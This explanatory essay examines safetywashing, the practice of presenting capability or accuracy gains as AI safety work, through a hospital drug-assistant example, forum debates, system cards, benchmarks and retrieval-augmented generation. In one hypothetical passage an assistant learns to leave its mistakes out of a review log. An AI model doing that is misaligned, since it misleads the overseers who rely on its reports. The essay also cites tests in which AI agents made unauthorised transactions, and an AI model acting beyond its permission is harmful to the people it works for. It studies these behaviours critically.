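# When capability techniques are presented as AI safety techniques: how to judge the claim

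## Capability, reliability and safety, and the charge of safetywashing

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause harm, from everyday accidents to large-scale catastrophes, and how people can prevent it. Because a system that makes fewer mistakes causes less accidental harm, developers and researchers often present methods that raise accuracy as progress in AI safety. Sometimes this claim is justified, but when it isn't, critics call it safetywashing, after greenwashing, the practice of advertising a product as kinder to the environment than it is.

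Whether a given claim is safetywashing depends on the differences between capability, reliability and safety, which people usually don't distinguish when they talk about "safe AI". One example is enough to show these differences.

### One assistant, several kinds of harm

Hospital staff might use an AI assistant to answer questions about medicines. The assistant is built on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a large amount of existing text. The assistant's capability is what it can do, which researchers measure by its performance on tasks such as medical exam questions. Its reliability is how consistently it does its intended task without error. If it works out the correct dose of an antibiotic for a child nine times in ten, but gives a dose ten times too high on the tenth, it is capable of the task but not reliable.

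If the model made the number up, engineers call the answer a hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. One standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents relevant to the question, here perhaps a page of the hospital's drug handbook, and gives them to the model to answer from. RAG is a form of grounding, which means tying a model's answer to given sources or checking it against them. Another standard remedy is a domain constraint, which is any method that limits a model to one subject, task, set of tools or set of rules. The hospital could use one to make the assistant discuss medicines and decline to discuss the stock market.

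Another user at the same terminal asks which drug on the ward would kill a relative without arousing suspicion. If the assistant helps, that is misuse, which means a person using an AI system to cause harm. The problem isn't inaccuracy. The answer may be correct, cite a source and stay well within the permitted subject, and an assistant that hallucinated would be less useful to this user.

Misalignment is a different problem, in which a system pursues aims, or shows tendencies, that its developers and users did not intend. Suppose a hospital committee reviews the assistant's errors using a log that the assistant writes, and the assistant's training happened to reward short logs. The assistant may have learned to leave out mistakes that the committee would not otherwise notice. It could then mislead its overseers while giving nearly every patient the right dose.

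Asking the assistant more questions about doses will not expose a falsified log, because those questions test truthfulness, which is whether what a model says matches the world. The log is a matter of honesty, which is whether what a model says matches what it holds to be true. An assistant that repeats a misprint from the handbook is untruthful but honest. The committee also needs to know the assistant's propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it has the choice. Learning only that it is able to falsify a log doesn't help much.

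The wrong dose, the help for the poisoner and the doctored log are separate problems, and each can get better or worse without the others changing. Connecting the assistant to the drug handbook probably makes wrong doses rarer, but it leaves the log as doctored as before and may give the poisoner a better answer. Training the assistant to refuse poisoners doesn't change any child's dose. If the assistant is rewarded for complete logs, the committee will see more errors than last month, even though the assistant is no worse at its job.

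Capability and safety are related, which can make it hard to tell a gain in one from a gain in the other. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) points out that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could cause more harm in malicious hands. Training a system to suit human preferences may steer it away from hazardous behaviour, but it may also make the system far more capable, because people prefer intelligent assistants. The paper compares this with ordinary computing, where engineers can tell a faster program from a more secure one fairly easily. It suggests that if speed and security were as hard to separate as capability and safety, someone might pass off a mere gain in speed as security research.

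None of this is an argument against reliability. A child who gets the right dose is better off, whatever the vendor calls the method, and if an AI system controls something large enough, an ordinary error could be catastrophic. But it is unclear how much we can learn about the poisoner and the log from a gain in reliability.

### Where the word came from

Adam Scholl proposed the term "safetywashing" in a 2022 post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. One reader replied that people in AI ethics had already been using the word in 2018. Scholl's opening example was a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. Scholl wrote that Chevron spent little on the butterflies and many millions on television advertisements about them. Scholl expected something similar in AI alignment, the branch of safety research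 that tries to make systems pursue the aims people intend. As money and attention flowed into the field, more people would have reason to make their projects look more relevant to it than they were.

Scholl had in mind a new company that planned to train transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to use every API in the world. (An API lets one program give instructions to another.) The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the argument, the work would help alignment because it involved collecting feedback about people's preferences, and because people often wish that AI systems could act in the physical world more easily. Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but admitted knowing nothing about it beyond the company's website.

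The company's conclusion would not follow even if both its premises were true, because neither identifies a harm that becomes less likely. A system that can operate any software on request is more useful to the hospital and, it seems, to the poisoner as well.

Scholl allowed that greenwashing can be sincere and can do some good. Hotels put up signs asking guests to reuse their towels, and Scholl guessed that the signs do the environment slightly more good than harm and that some of the people who put them up earnestly care. This matters for the later dispute over the word "safetywashing", because it means that sincere people can do it too. One reader described leaving a well-paid job to become a policy trainee in the European Parliament, and concluding afterwards that the aim had been to do something that looked like a contribution to AI safety, with only a strained account of how the work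 would make AI safer.

Readers of the post also argued about a remedy. Some researchers had begun to attach a questionnaire to their papers, in which anyone who claims that a paper reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) has to explain how. One sceptic, who had spent about two years building a forecasting platform before deciding that the work didn't really matter for alignment, read the completed form for a paper on AI forecasting and was not persuaded. The sceptic argued that, at that level of abstraction, almost any AI paper could be said to help in some corner case. The sceptic also feared that if such forms became common, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something, which would produce more safetywashing. A defender answered that researchers were already making these claims to funders in conversation,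 where they could tailor them to the listener, and that a written claim at least gives critics something fixed to challenge. The defender's argument is stronger, provided that critics do challenge the claims, because an unchallenged form only promotes the paper.

By early 2023 a second post, *Beware safety-washing*, had defined the idea more fully as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company. According to the post, a company might concentrate on whatever approach to safety is convenient. It might say "safety" but mean some other quality that the public wants, such as freedom from bias. Or it might set up a safety team and feature it in the press but give it little power.

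The post then lists the harms, mostly by analogy with green and "humane" labels on consumer goods. People lose track of which measures matter, as when someone who wants to help the climate focuses on hotel towels. Some work for or fund a harmful company because they misunderstand what it does. False security leads people to prepare less for the danger that remains. And a company that already gets credit for being safe has less reason to spend money on actual safety. For a hospital choosing an assistant, the obvious worry is false security. If the hospital reads that the product is "safe" because it cites its sources, it may never test what the assistant tells a poisoner. The post doesn't measure any of these harms, and its author disclaims expertise and says there was no time for a careful report, so they are best treated as plausible mechanisms rather than findings.

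### Defining the word by what a technique does

Both posts define safetywashing as a kind of misleading, so an accuser has to show that somebody created a false impression. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, instead base their definition on what the technique contributes. They start from differential safety progress, meaning technical improvements that "disproportionately improve safety properties of AI systems relative to other attributes". Under their definition, safetywashing happens when people regard a technique as safety research although it makes no such improvement.

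Suppose the vendor of the hospital assistant swaps in a larger model, and wrong doses fall from eight in a thousand to four. The larger model also writes better discharge letters and scores higher on exams in law and chemistry. The fall in wrong doses is therefore what we would expect from a more capable model, and the vendor has made no differential progress. Suppose instead that the vendor keeps the old model and trains it to refuse requests for help with poisoning someone. It used to help with 60 in a hundred such requests and now helps with 10, while its exam scores stay the same. Safety has then improved by more than a general gain in capability would explain.

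Other people can check the definition, which is a real advantage. But under it, a technique can prevent harm and still be safetywashing when it is presented as safety research. The larger model in the example halved the number of wrong doses, which made patients safer. Presenting the swap as safety research is still safetywashing under the definition of Ren and colleagues, because developers were going to build larger models anyway, and Ren and colleagues want safety research to add something to that standard course of development. The charge is about the label, not about whether to install the larger model, which may well be the right choice.

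Ren and colleagues think that attempts to settle by argument which research areas are differential have gone badly. They say that alignment theorists choose topics by reasoning from large-scale risks down to concrete problems, largely by intuition, while other researchers patch whatever flaws current systems show. Either approach can lead to a topic that is hard to tell apart from general capability. *Safetywashing* sets out arguments for and against working on alignment. The argument for is that alignment concerns how far people can direct a system towards chosen goals (its "aimability"), which is separate from what the system can do. The argument against is that people prefer smarter models, so training a system to satisfy their preferences trains it to be generally smarter. Both arguments sound reasonable, but they lead to opposite recommendations. Ren and colleagues therefore turned to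 measurement, and found that scores on many safety benchmarks (standard tests of some safety property) rise and fall with general capability.

Ren and colleagues warn that where safety and capability are this closely tied, a developer can advertise a capability advance, such as a larger model, as progress on safety. The hospital assistant shows other ways a capability technique can come to be called a safety technique. If a team with "safety" in its name builds the document search, colleagues may come to think of document search as a safety method, though nobody has argued that it is one. The vendor's marketing department has an obvious reason to call the search a safety feature. A university group that wants to improve the search may find that a foundation funds AI safety but not search engines, and so describe its project as AI safety. Of these three groups, only the marketing department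 is a likely suspect for deceit, and the colleagues can be mistaken without anyone having said anything false.

### Does the word accuse anyone?

Some people still heard an accusation. In August 2025 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, used his LessWrong thread, *evhub's Shortform*, to urge readers to apply to the Anthropic Fellows Program. Anthropic had announced the programme as a pilot in AI safety research, in which 10 to 15 fellows would work full-time with a mentor for six months. It now says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. A critic replied to Hubinger's post that two papers from the latest round were not about AI safety.

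The critic spent the most effort on *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, which presents an algorithm that draws skills out of a language model without labels, so no person has to mark answers as right or wrong. It did about as well as training on human labels in tests of common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), mathematics and helpfulness (Alpaca). To the critic, this looked like one of the most capability-improving things anyone could research. The case for calling it safety work rested partly on the claim that the method makes models more truthful, helpful and harmless. The critic doubted the tests' construct validity, that is, whether they measure what they are supposed to. TruthfulQA checks whether a model correctly answers questions that many people get wrong, which has little to do with honesty. Alpaca consists almost wholly of innocuous requests, such as one for a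 sudoku puzzle, so it can hardly show that a model is harmless.

A second defence was that the method contributes to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot check themselves. The critic replied that the algorithm works by making a model's answers coherent with one another, and that many different sets of goals are coherent.

The discussion then turned to the word "safetywashing". One participant did not mind if about a sixth of the projects turned out not to be mainly about safety and another sixth served both capability and safety, but considered safetywashing one of the bigger problems. The critic asked whether branding capability research as safety research wasn't a central example of safetywashing, and later added that the researchers probably hadn't done it on purpose. The reply was that one common sense of the word, in which a company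 advertises its safety for good publicity, includes intent, so "accidental safetywashing" makes as much sense as accidental first-degree murder.

Another participant, who knew several of the researchers, wrote under evhub's post that terms like safetywashing amount to "a personal attack on the researchers involved and their motivations". On this view, critics could just call the work bad safety research, because people can be wrong about whether their work helps, and a mistake is a more likely explanation than a corrupt motive, which needs further evidence.

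The opposing side denied that the word implies conscious deceit. One commenter wrote that billions of dollars are at stake, and that anybody would be suspicious of researchers working on "cigarette safety" at a tobacco company. Those researchers need not be scheming, since they might have talked themselves into believing that their work is good. The commenter used "safetywashing" to mean work whose errors consistently favor the company's finances or reputation, whatever the people doing it believe. Another participant agreed that people like Habryka, one of the commenters, make no claim about anyone's mental state, but thought that researchers could still be morally accountable for safetywashing they did not intend.

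That last point explains much of the anger in this dispute. The word "safetywashing" implies blame even when it doesn't imply intent, so people had reason to hear it as an attack. But the other side is right that the word can be used without implying intent. Scholl's example of hotel signs already allowed that the people responsible might be sincere, and the definition by Ren and colleagues does not require a motive.

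The thread produced very little evidence about the researchers' motives that an outsider could check. The participant who knew them vouched for their sincerity and noted that no one seemed to have left Anthropic and spoken publicly of deliberate safetywashing. Another commenter, who had talked to people who had worked closely with the company, guessed that some of them would call it deliberate safetywashing, and that they kept quiet in public partly because Anthropic had asked people to sign non-disclosure agreements. A commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, held that a significant part of the AI safety community makes excuses for the large AI companies because it benefits from them financially. The commenter contrasted this with virology, where few people from the same circles found companies to "do biocontainment better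 than the competitors". This comparison is not evidence about any particular paper.

The rest of this section judges claims, not the motives behind them. Incentives have some bearing on how closely to check a claim. Even the participant who defended the researchers allowed that a corrupt motive was a reasonable hypothesis to consider, and a buyer can fairly ask for more evidence from a company that profits if its claim is believed. But the hospital cannot find out what the vendor's staff sincerely believe, and even if it could, it would still not know how often the assistant helps a poisoner or what the assistant leaves out of the log.

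## Restating a safety claim as a change in a named harm

The hospital can ask the vendor which harm the product makes rarer, and by how much. Product pages and safety reports often leave this out. Over the past few years, AI developers have come to treat factual errors as a safety issue, usually without saying whom the errors hurt.

### How factual errors came to count as safety

In 2022 Google still scored safety and groundedness separately. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a family of language models for conversation and rated their answers on both. Safety meant keeping to a set of human values, for instance by avoiding harmful suggestions and unfair bias. Groundedness meant that authoritative sources supported an answer's claims about the outside world. Larger models held better conversations, but size alone did less for safety and groundedness. To improve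 those, the researchers trained the models further on examples that people had labelled and let them look things up. Because the scores were separate, readers could see whether a gain in one came with a gain in the other.

In a safety update from around the time it released GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI wrote that its models had become significantly safer, partly because of "building smarter models which typically make fewer factual errors". It added that smarter models are less likely to produce harmful content even when users try to trick them, and that it had invested in safety work. The part about smarter models is close to the relabelling that Ren and colleagues warn about.

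OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub*, a public page of test results launched in May 2025, covers four kinds of evaluation. One measures hallucinations with two quizzes, one of about four thousand short factual questions and the other of questions about people. The others test whether a model complies with requests for disallowed content, whether it withstands jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass its refusals), and whether it follows the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. NBC Miami's report on the launch listed hallucinations first among the tests, ahead of jailbreaks and harmful content.

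System cards, the reports released with new models, show that developers don't agree on where hallucinations belong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers them in a chapter called "Observed Safety Challenges and Evaluations". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers them in a separate chapter from model safety and alignment, and its opening list of the seven most important things to know about the safety of the launch doesn't include factual errors.

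Anthropic, by contrast, reports hallucination in its alignment assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, alongside resistance to misuse and risky behaviour the model starts on its own. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic groups factual hallucinations with tests of honesty. There is a case for this, since a model that invents an answer may be misrepresenting what it knows. But the model may also be honestly mistaken, and the hospital can't tell which from an error rate.

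Google has changed how it categorizes work on factual accuracy since LaMDA. Google DeepMind published the *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), a set of 3,513 test items for factual accuracy, under the heading "Responsibility & Safety". One question asks who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 3 Pro model made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that require a web search. This improves a product that people use to find information, but it's hard to think of anyone who would be harmed by a wrong answer to the harmonica question.

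Companies that sell AI tools to other businesses have more reason to use the word "safety". Microsoft sells a set of controls called Foundry Safety, and lists groundedness detection there beside filters for violent and hateful content. But when Microsoft says which harms the system monitors, it names only hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and an unsupported answer about a drug fits none of these categories.

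Microsoft's technical documentation, *Groundedness detection*, describes a tool that compares a model's answer with source documents and flags whatever they don't support. Microsoft writes that this reduces the risk of fabricated output and, in medical question-answering, the risk of medical errors. In one example, a summary gives a patient's name as Kevin, the source says Jane, and the tool changes Kevin to Jane. This corrects an error if the source is right, but introduces one if the patient is really called Kevin. That is presumably why Microsoft tells customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date, particularly in healthcare.

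Amazon's cloud business, AWS, makes the most confident claim. Its *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) introduced "a safeguard" that turns a customer's written rules into formal logic and checks a model's answers against them. AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". On its product page, AWS lists the check first among its "industry-leading safety protections", ahead of filters for harmful text and images.

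### The Pieces settlement

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Its software summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff, and at least four large Texas hospitals used it. Paxton's investigation found that the company's figures were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that when it advertises such a figure, it will explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor assess the claim.

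Those terms address what was wrong with the number. A hospital that reads "less than one in 100,000" needs to know what the 100,000 are. If they are summaries, the product is extremely reliable. If they are single statements, and a summary contains 50 of them, as many as one summary in 2,000 could contain a severe error. The hospital also needs to know who decides whether a hallucination is severe. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, someone would have to check about 300,000 cases and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000.

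### The form of a testable claim

The hospital could test a claim of the form "technique T, in system S, lowers the likelihood or severity of harm H, by mechanism M, compared with baseline B."

For the ward assistant, the vendor might say that searching the drug handbook (T) in the assistant as nurses use it (S) reduces the number of children who receive ten times the right dose (H) compared with the same assistant without the search (B), because the assistant takes the dose from the current page instead of from memory (M). The hospital would know how to test whether this is true.

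A vendor might claim that a hospital's AI assistant is safer because it can search a drug handbook. The harm named in the restated claim should be something that happens to somebody. A wrong answer isn't yet a harm, because a pharmacist may catch it. The baseline should be the same system without the technique. Otherwise, the vendor could switch to a larger model at the same time and credit the search with the whole improvement. The mechanism matters because the hospital can use it to judge where the benefit will probably stop. If the assistant does better because it reads the dose in the handbook, the hospital shouldn't expect the same improvement for drugs the handbook leaves out.

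Developers can make claims of this kind. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes tests of a written policy that tells a model when to stop and ask for the user's approval. The tests used simulated workplaces and deliberately ambiguous instructions. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it. This claim has all five parts, but because the tests were designed to be difficult, the rates don't measure how often models make unauthorised transactions in real offices.

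The same results show why a safety claim has to specify the system and the harm. The policy did much less for Astra, whose rate of unauthorised transactions was already down to 6.8% and fell to 4.3%. Astra's rate of leaking data went from 4.3% to 4.5%, which is most likely noise but certainly isn't an improvement. Saying only that "confirmation policies make AI agents safer" would hide these differences between systems and between harms.

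Of the claims described earlier, only the one behind LaMDA's safety score has all five parts.

| Claim | Technique and system | Harm | Mechanism | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA's safety score | Further training on labelled examples, in LaMDA | Harmful suggestions, unfair bias | The system discards draft answers that it rates unsafe | The model before that training |
| OpenAI on hallucination | Several changes to training, in GPT-5 | Missing (factual errors stand in for it) | Better use of web search, less invention from memory | Earlier OpenAI models |
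| Google DeepMind on factual accuracy | Technique missing; Gemini 3 Pro | Missing | Missing | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Microsoft on groundedness | Groundedness detection, in whatever the customer builds | Medical errors, for medical uses | Comparison of the answer with a source | Missing |
| AWS on Automated Reasoning | A check in formal logic, in whatever the customer builds | Missing (incorrect answers stand in for it) | Proof that an answer agrees or conflicts with the rules | Missing |
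| Pieces | The product as a whole | "Severe" hallucinations | Missing | Missing |

OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, gave 78% fewer responses with at least one major factual error than its predecessor, o3. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much any one change to the training contributed.

Two smaller models in the same card show why it matters how a model reduces errors. On SimpleQA, without web access, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and hallucinated on 26%, while its predecessor, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and hallucinated on 75%. The newer model was no more accurate, and seems to have improved by declining to answer questions it would otherwise have got wrong. On the ward, a nurse who got no answer would have to check the handbook, which is safer than using a made-up dose if the handbook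 is at hand and the nurse has time to look. A model that gave more correct doses would also reduce errors, but it would fail in different situations.

AWS has the opposite problem, because it describes the mechanism well but gives a number that's hard to interpret. Suppose the hospital runs the check on 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right and 50 wrong. If "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" means that the check recognises 99% of the right answers, the figure doesn't measure how many of the 50 wrong ones it catches. If it means that 99% of all verdicts are correct, ten verdicts are mistaken, and in the worst case the check let through ten wrong answers, a fifth of the total. The share could be higher still, because AWS claims only "up to" 99%.

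AWS describes the limits of its guarantee more openly in its documentation than in its advertising. According to *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the guarantee covers only the parts of an answer that the customer's rules have variables for. In AWS's example, a student says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", and the check might pass this as valid if nothing in the rules captures whether a note is fake. The check also relies on language models to translate ordinary sentences into logic before the mathematical proof begins, and that translation can be wrong. It doesn't protect against malicious instructions hidden in the input, and it reports problems without blocking the answer, so the customer has to decide what to do about them.

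The product may still be very useful to a benefits office with a long rulebook. But the poisoner from the ward could ask a question that no rule covers, and the check would not flag it.

### What officials count as severe

After a vendor names a harm, readers still need to judge how severe it is, and official documents set different thresholds for severity.

The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, lists "valid and reliable" and "safe" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST presents validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. This definition of safety sets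 no minimum number of victims, so the wrong dose for one child is a failure of safety as well as of reliability.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law for developers of the most advanced models, covers much larger harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. An unintentional dosing error that injured 60 patients at once would probably still fall outside the definition, because it is not one of these acts.

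The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks that developers who sign its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Hallucination isn't one of the four, but an appendix lists it, along with unreliable performance, among the model tendencies that can be sources of systemic risk. A developer could therefore argue that reducing hallucinations lowers a systemic risk, but would have to show how.

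The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include reliability problems and loss of control, under separate headings. The wrong dose would be a reliability problem, while the doctored log is closer to loss of control. The poisoner belongs under malicious use.

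A vendor can therefore be right to call a product safer in NIST's sense even if the product does nothing to reduce catastrophic risk as California defines it. The hospital probably cares most about NIST's sense. Someone who funds research to prevent catastrophes should want to know which sense is meant before paying for the work.

### From a benchmark score to a risk

Developers who want evidence about a named harm usually use a benchmark. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that most would supply only part of what the claim needs. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result is a pass/fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. 170 (81%) cover only predefined risks, for example with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Such a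 list could easily include a question about poisons, but it would not reveal the doctored log unless somebody had already thought of it. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, also raises the concern that a safety score can improve while the property it stands for remains uncertain. It recommends reporting capability, behaviour under attack and openness about governance separately rather than as a single safety score.

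Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction for one of these gaps. A refusal rate tells a reader how often a model turns down harmful requests on a test, where the test's designers chose how many requests of each kind to include. Real users ask for some things far more often than others. So they calculate:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence here is the share of real queries that fall into a category, as measured in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 97.8% of the test's self-harm requests and failed to refuse the other 2.2%. Such requests make up 0.05% of real queries. Multiplying the two rates gives about 11 unrefused self-harm requests per million queries.

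The same sum doesn't work for every row of the published table:

| Category | Refusal rate as printed | Prevalence | Result as printed | Result by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 7.9 × 10⁻³ | 1.15 × 10⁻² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5.93 × 10⁻² | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 9.0 × 10⁻³ |

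For violence, (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, not 0.0115. For sexual content, (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 is about 0.0090, not 0.0012. The two categories' refusal rates and results were probably swapped in the main table. The paper's appendix lists refusal rates of 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, and with those rates the formula gives 0.0115 for sexual content and 0.0012 for violence.

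Sexual content gets through about ten times as often as violent content, mainly because people ask for it more than seven times as often, but the printed table has the two reversed. This matters to anyone who uses the table to decide what to work on. The mistake doesn't change the broader point that two categories with similar refusal rates can differ about tenfold in how often users see the content. But the result depends on WildChat's users resembling those of the system in question, and they surely don't resemble the users on a hospital ward.

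The frequency of a harm still leaves out its severity. Suppose 1 in 100,000 questions to the ward assistant is a request about poisoning a relative, and the assistant helps with 10% of those requests. That makes one harmful answer per million questions. If half of all questions are about doses and 0.4% of the dosing answers are wrong, there are 2,000 wrong doses per million questions. To compare the two harms, the hospital would also have to know how many wrong doses the staff catch and how likely the answer about poisoning is to lead to a death.

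Yu and colleagues use court awards to convert a jailbreak rate into an expected legal cost for copyright infringement. In the test they start from, 0.6% of jailbreaks asking for copyrighted material succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo. They assume that about 1% of queries are jailbreaks of this kind, that about 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, and that a medium-sized platform gets 3.65 million queries a year. Together, these figures imply 0.44 legal cases a year. At a typical award of $31,591, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year, in line with their rounded figure of $10,000. The 1% counts jailbreak attempts of every kind, so it is only a stand-in for the share that ask for copyrighted material. The typical award is also a midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and a few awards in the millions pull the true average above it.

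Some safety researchers doubt that such calculations suit AI at all. Yu and colleagues cite the argument that AI failures arise from interactions between people, institutions and software rather than from parts that fail at a known rate, so a precise-looking probability could give false assurance. Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use risk estimates to compare orders of magnitude and then add safety margins. This reply seems right for the wrong dose, because a hospital can count such errors, but much less convincing for the doctored log, because nobody knows how often assistants falsify unchecked records.

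Yu and colleagues also built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts that resulted in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. That difference is a reason for a public health official to look at ChatGPT first, but it is almost no help to a hospital deciding which of the two to buy, because the hospital will have the same number of patients either way.

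## What retrieval and grounding fix, and which errors remain

According to the claim about the ward assistant, searching the drug handbook would make tenfold overdoses rarer because the assistant would read the dose instead of recalling it. To judge whether that is plausible, the hospital needs to know how the search works and how it can fail.

### From the handbook to the answer

Before anyone asks a question, engineers split the documents into short pieces and index them. For *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) split the English Wikipedia into 20,464,398 paragraphs. In a drug handbook, the entry on an antibiotic might be split so that the children's doses are in one piece and the warning about kidney disease is in another. The search may then find the doses without the warning.

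When a nurse asks a question, a program called a retriever ranks the pieces and returns the k best matches. An and colleagues set k to five. Their retriever used BM25, an old formula that is still strong. It scores a text by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Other retrievers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An embedding search for "how much for a toddler" could find a page headed "paediatric dosing", although the two phrases share no words.

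The software then joins an instruction, the retrieved pieces and the question into a single input, and the language model writes a response to it. In the notation of An and colleagues, slightly simplified:

response with retrieval = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q)

response without retrieval = G(i′ ⊕ q)

G is the language model, i and i′ are instructions, D is the set of retrieved pieces, q is the question, and ⊕ means joining texts. G is the same in both lines because retrieval changes only the model's input and doesn't retrain it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an open-book exam.

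Models are usually instructed to answer only from the documents, but they don't always comply. An and colleagues read a sample of answers and often found material that the model had added from its own knowledge.

Many systems also cite their sources. The model can write the citations as it answers, or the software can add them afterwards. Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw, a legal research service, added them afterwards and withheld citations to overruled cases. Its tool sometimes gave a rule from such a case without a citation, which made the claims most likely to be false the hardest to check.

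Giving a model the right document greatly improves its accuracy. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, put 1,000 harmless questions to five small open models. The models answered 4–10% correctly without documents and 82–92% with documents that contained the answer. Accuracy fell to 20–33% when the researchers mixed in distracting documents and limited the amount of text that held the answer. Larger models probably cope better with distractions, but a vendor who quotes only the result with the right document leaves out the harder case.

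### Checking the answer against the source

A grounding check runs after the model writes its answer. In a typical design, software splits the answer into statements, and a second model checks whether the retrieved text supports each one. If the assistant writes, "Give 250 mg three times a day, with food," but the handbook page gives only the amount and the frequency, the check should pass those two statements and flag "with food." The system can then delete the flagged statement, rewrite it or warn the nurse.

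Like Microsoft's groundedness detection, the check can't verify that the source is right, so an answer that repeats a misprint or a dose from last year's edition passes. An answer also passes if the retriever returns the adult page for a question about a child and the assistant copies the adult dose correctly.

Magesh and colleagues therefore scored correctness and groundedness separately. In computer science, an answer is grounded if it sticks to the documents supplied, whatever their quality. Magesh and colleagues used a stricter definition, which required the documents to be the ones that govern the question.

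Two examples show the difference. Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, was asked about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered a real case with a real citation, but a different judge had written the opinion. In the other example, the tool was asked about abortion law and relied on a real, still valid case that described an older precedent, *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Anyone who checked only that the citations existed would have passed both answers.

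A position paper, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), argues that evaluators should ask whether a source justifies the specific claim, given the jurisdiction, the date and the source's standing. The hospital could similarly ask whether a handbook page is current and covers this form of the drug and a patient of this age. Software could check some of this, but only if someone records edition dates and patients' ages where the software can use them.

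### Missing knowledge

Retrieval is most useful when the model never learned the fact. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review of studies, describes a law exam in which OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, a rule about how far courts defer to government agencies. The Supreme Court had overruled the doctrine in June 2024, the month after o3's knowledge cutoff. A model that could search a current database might have found the decision.

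*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why such gaps lead to false statements. The argument begins with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts in that text follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model that never saw the date has no basis for an answer.

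The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text estimates how much the model has missed. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who reasoned that if many facts appear only once, many others probably never appear. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of this result for a setting without questions or the option of saying "I don't know".

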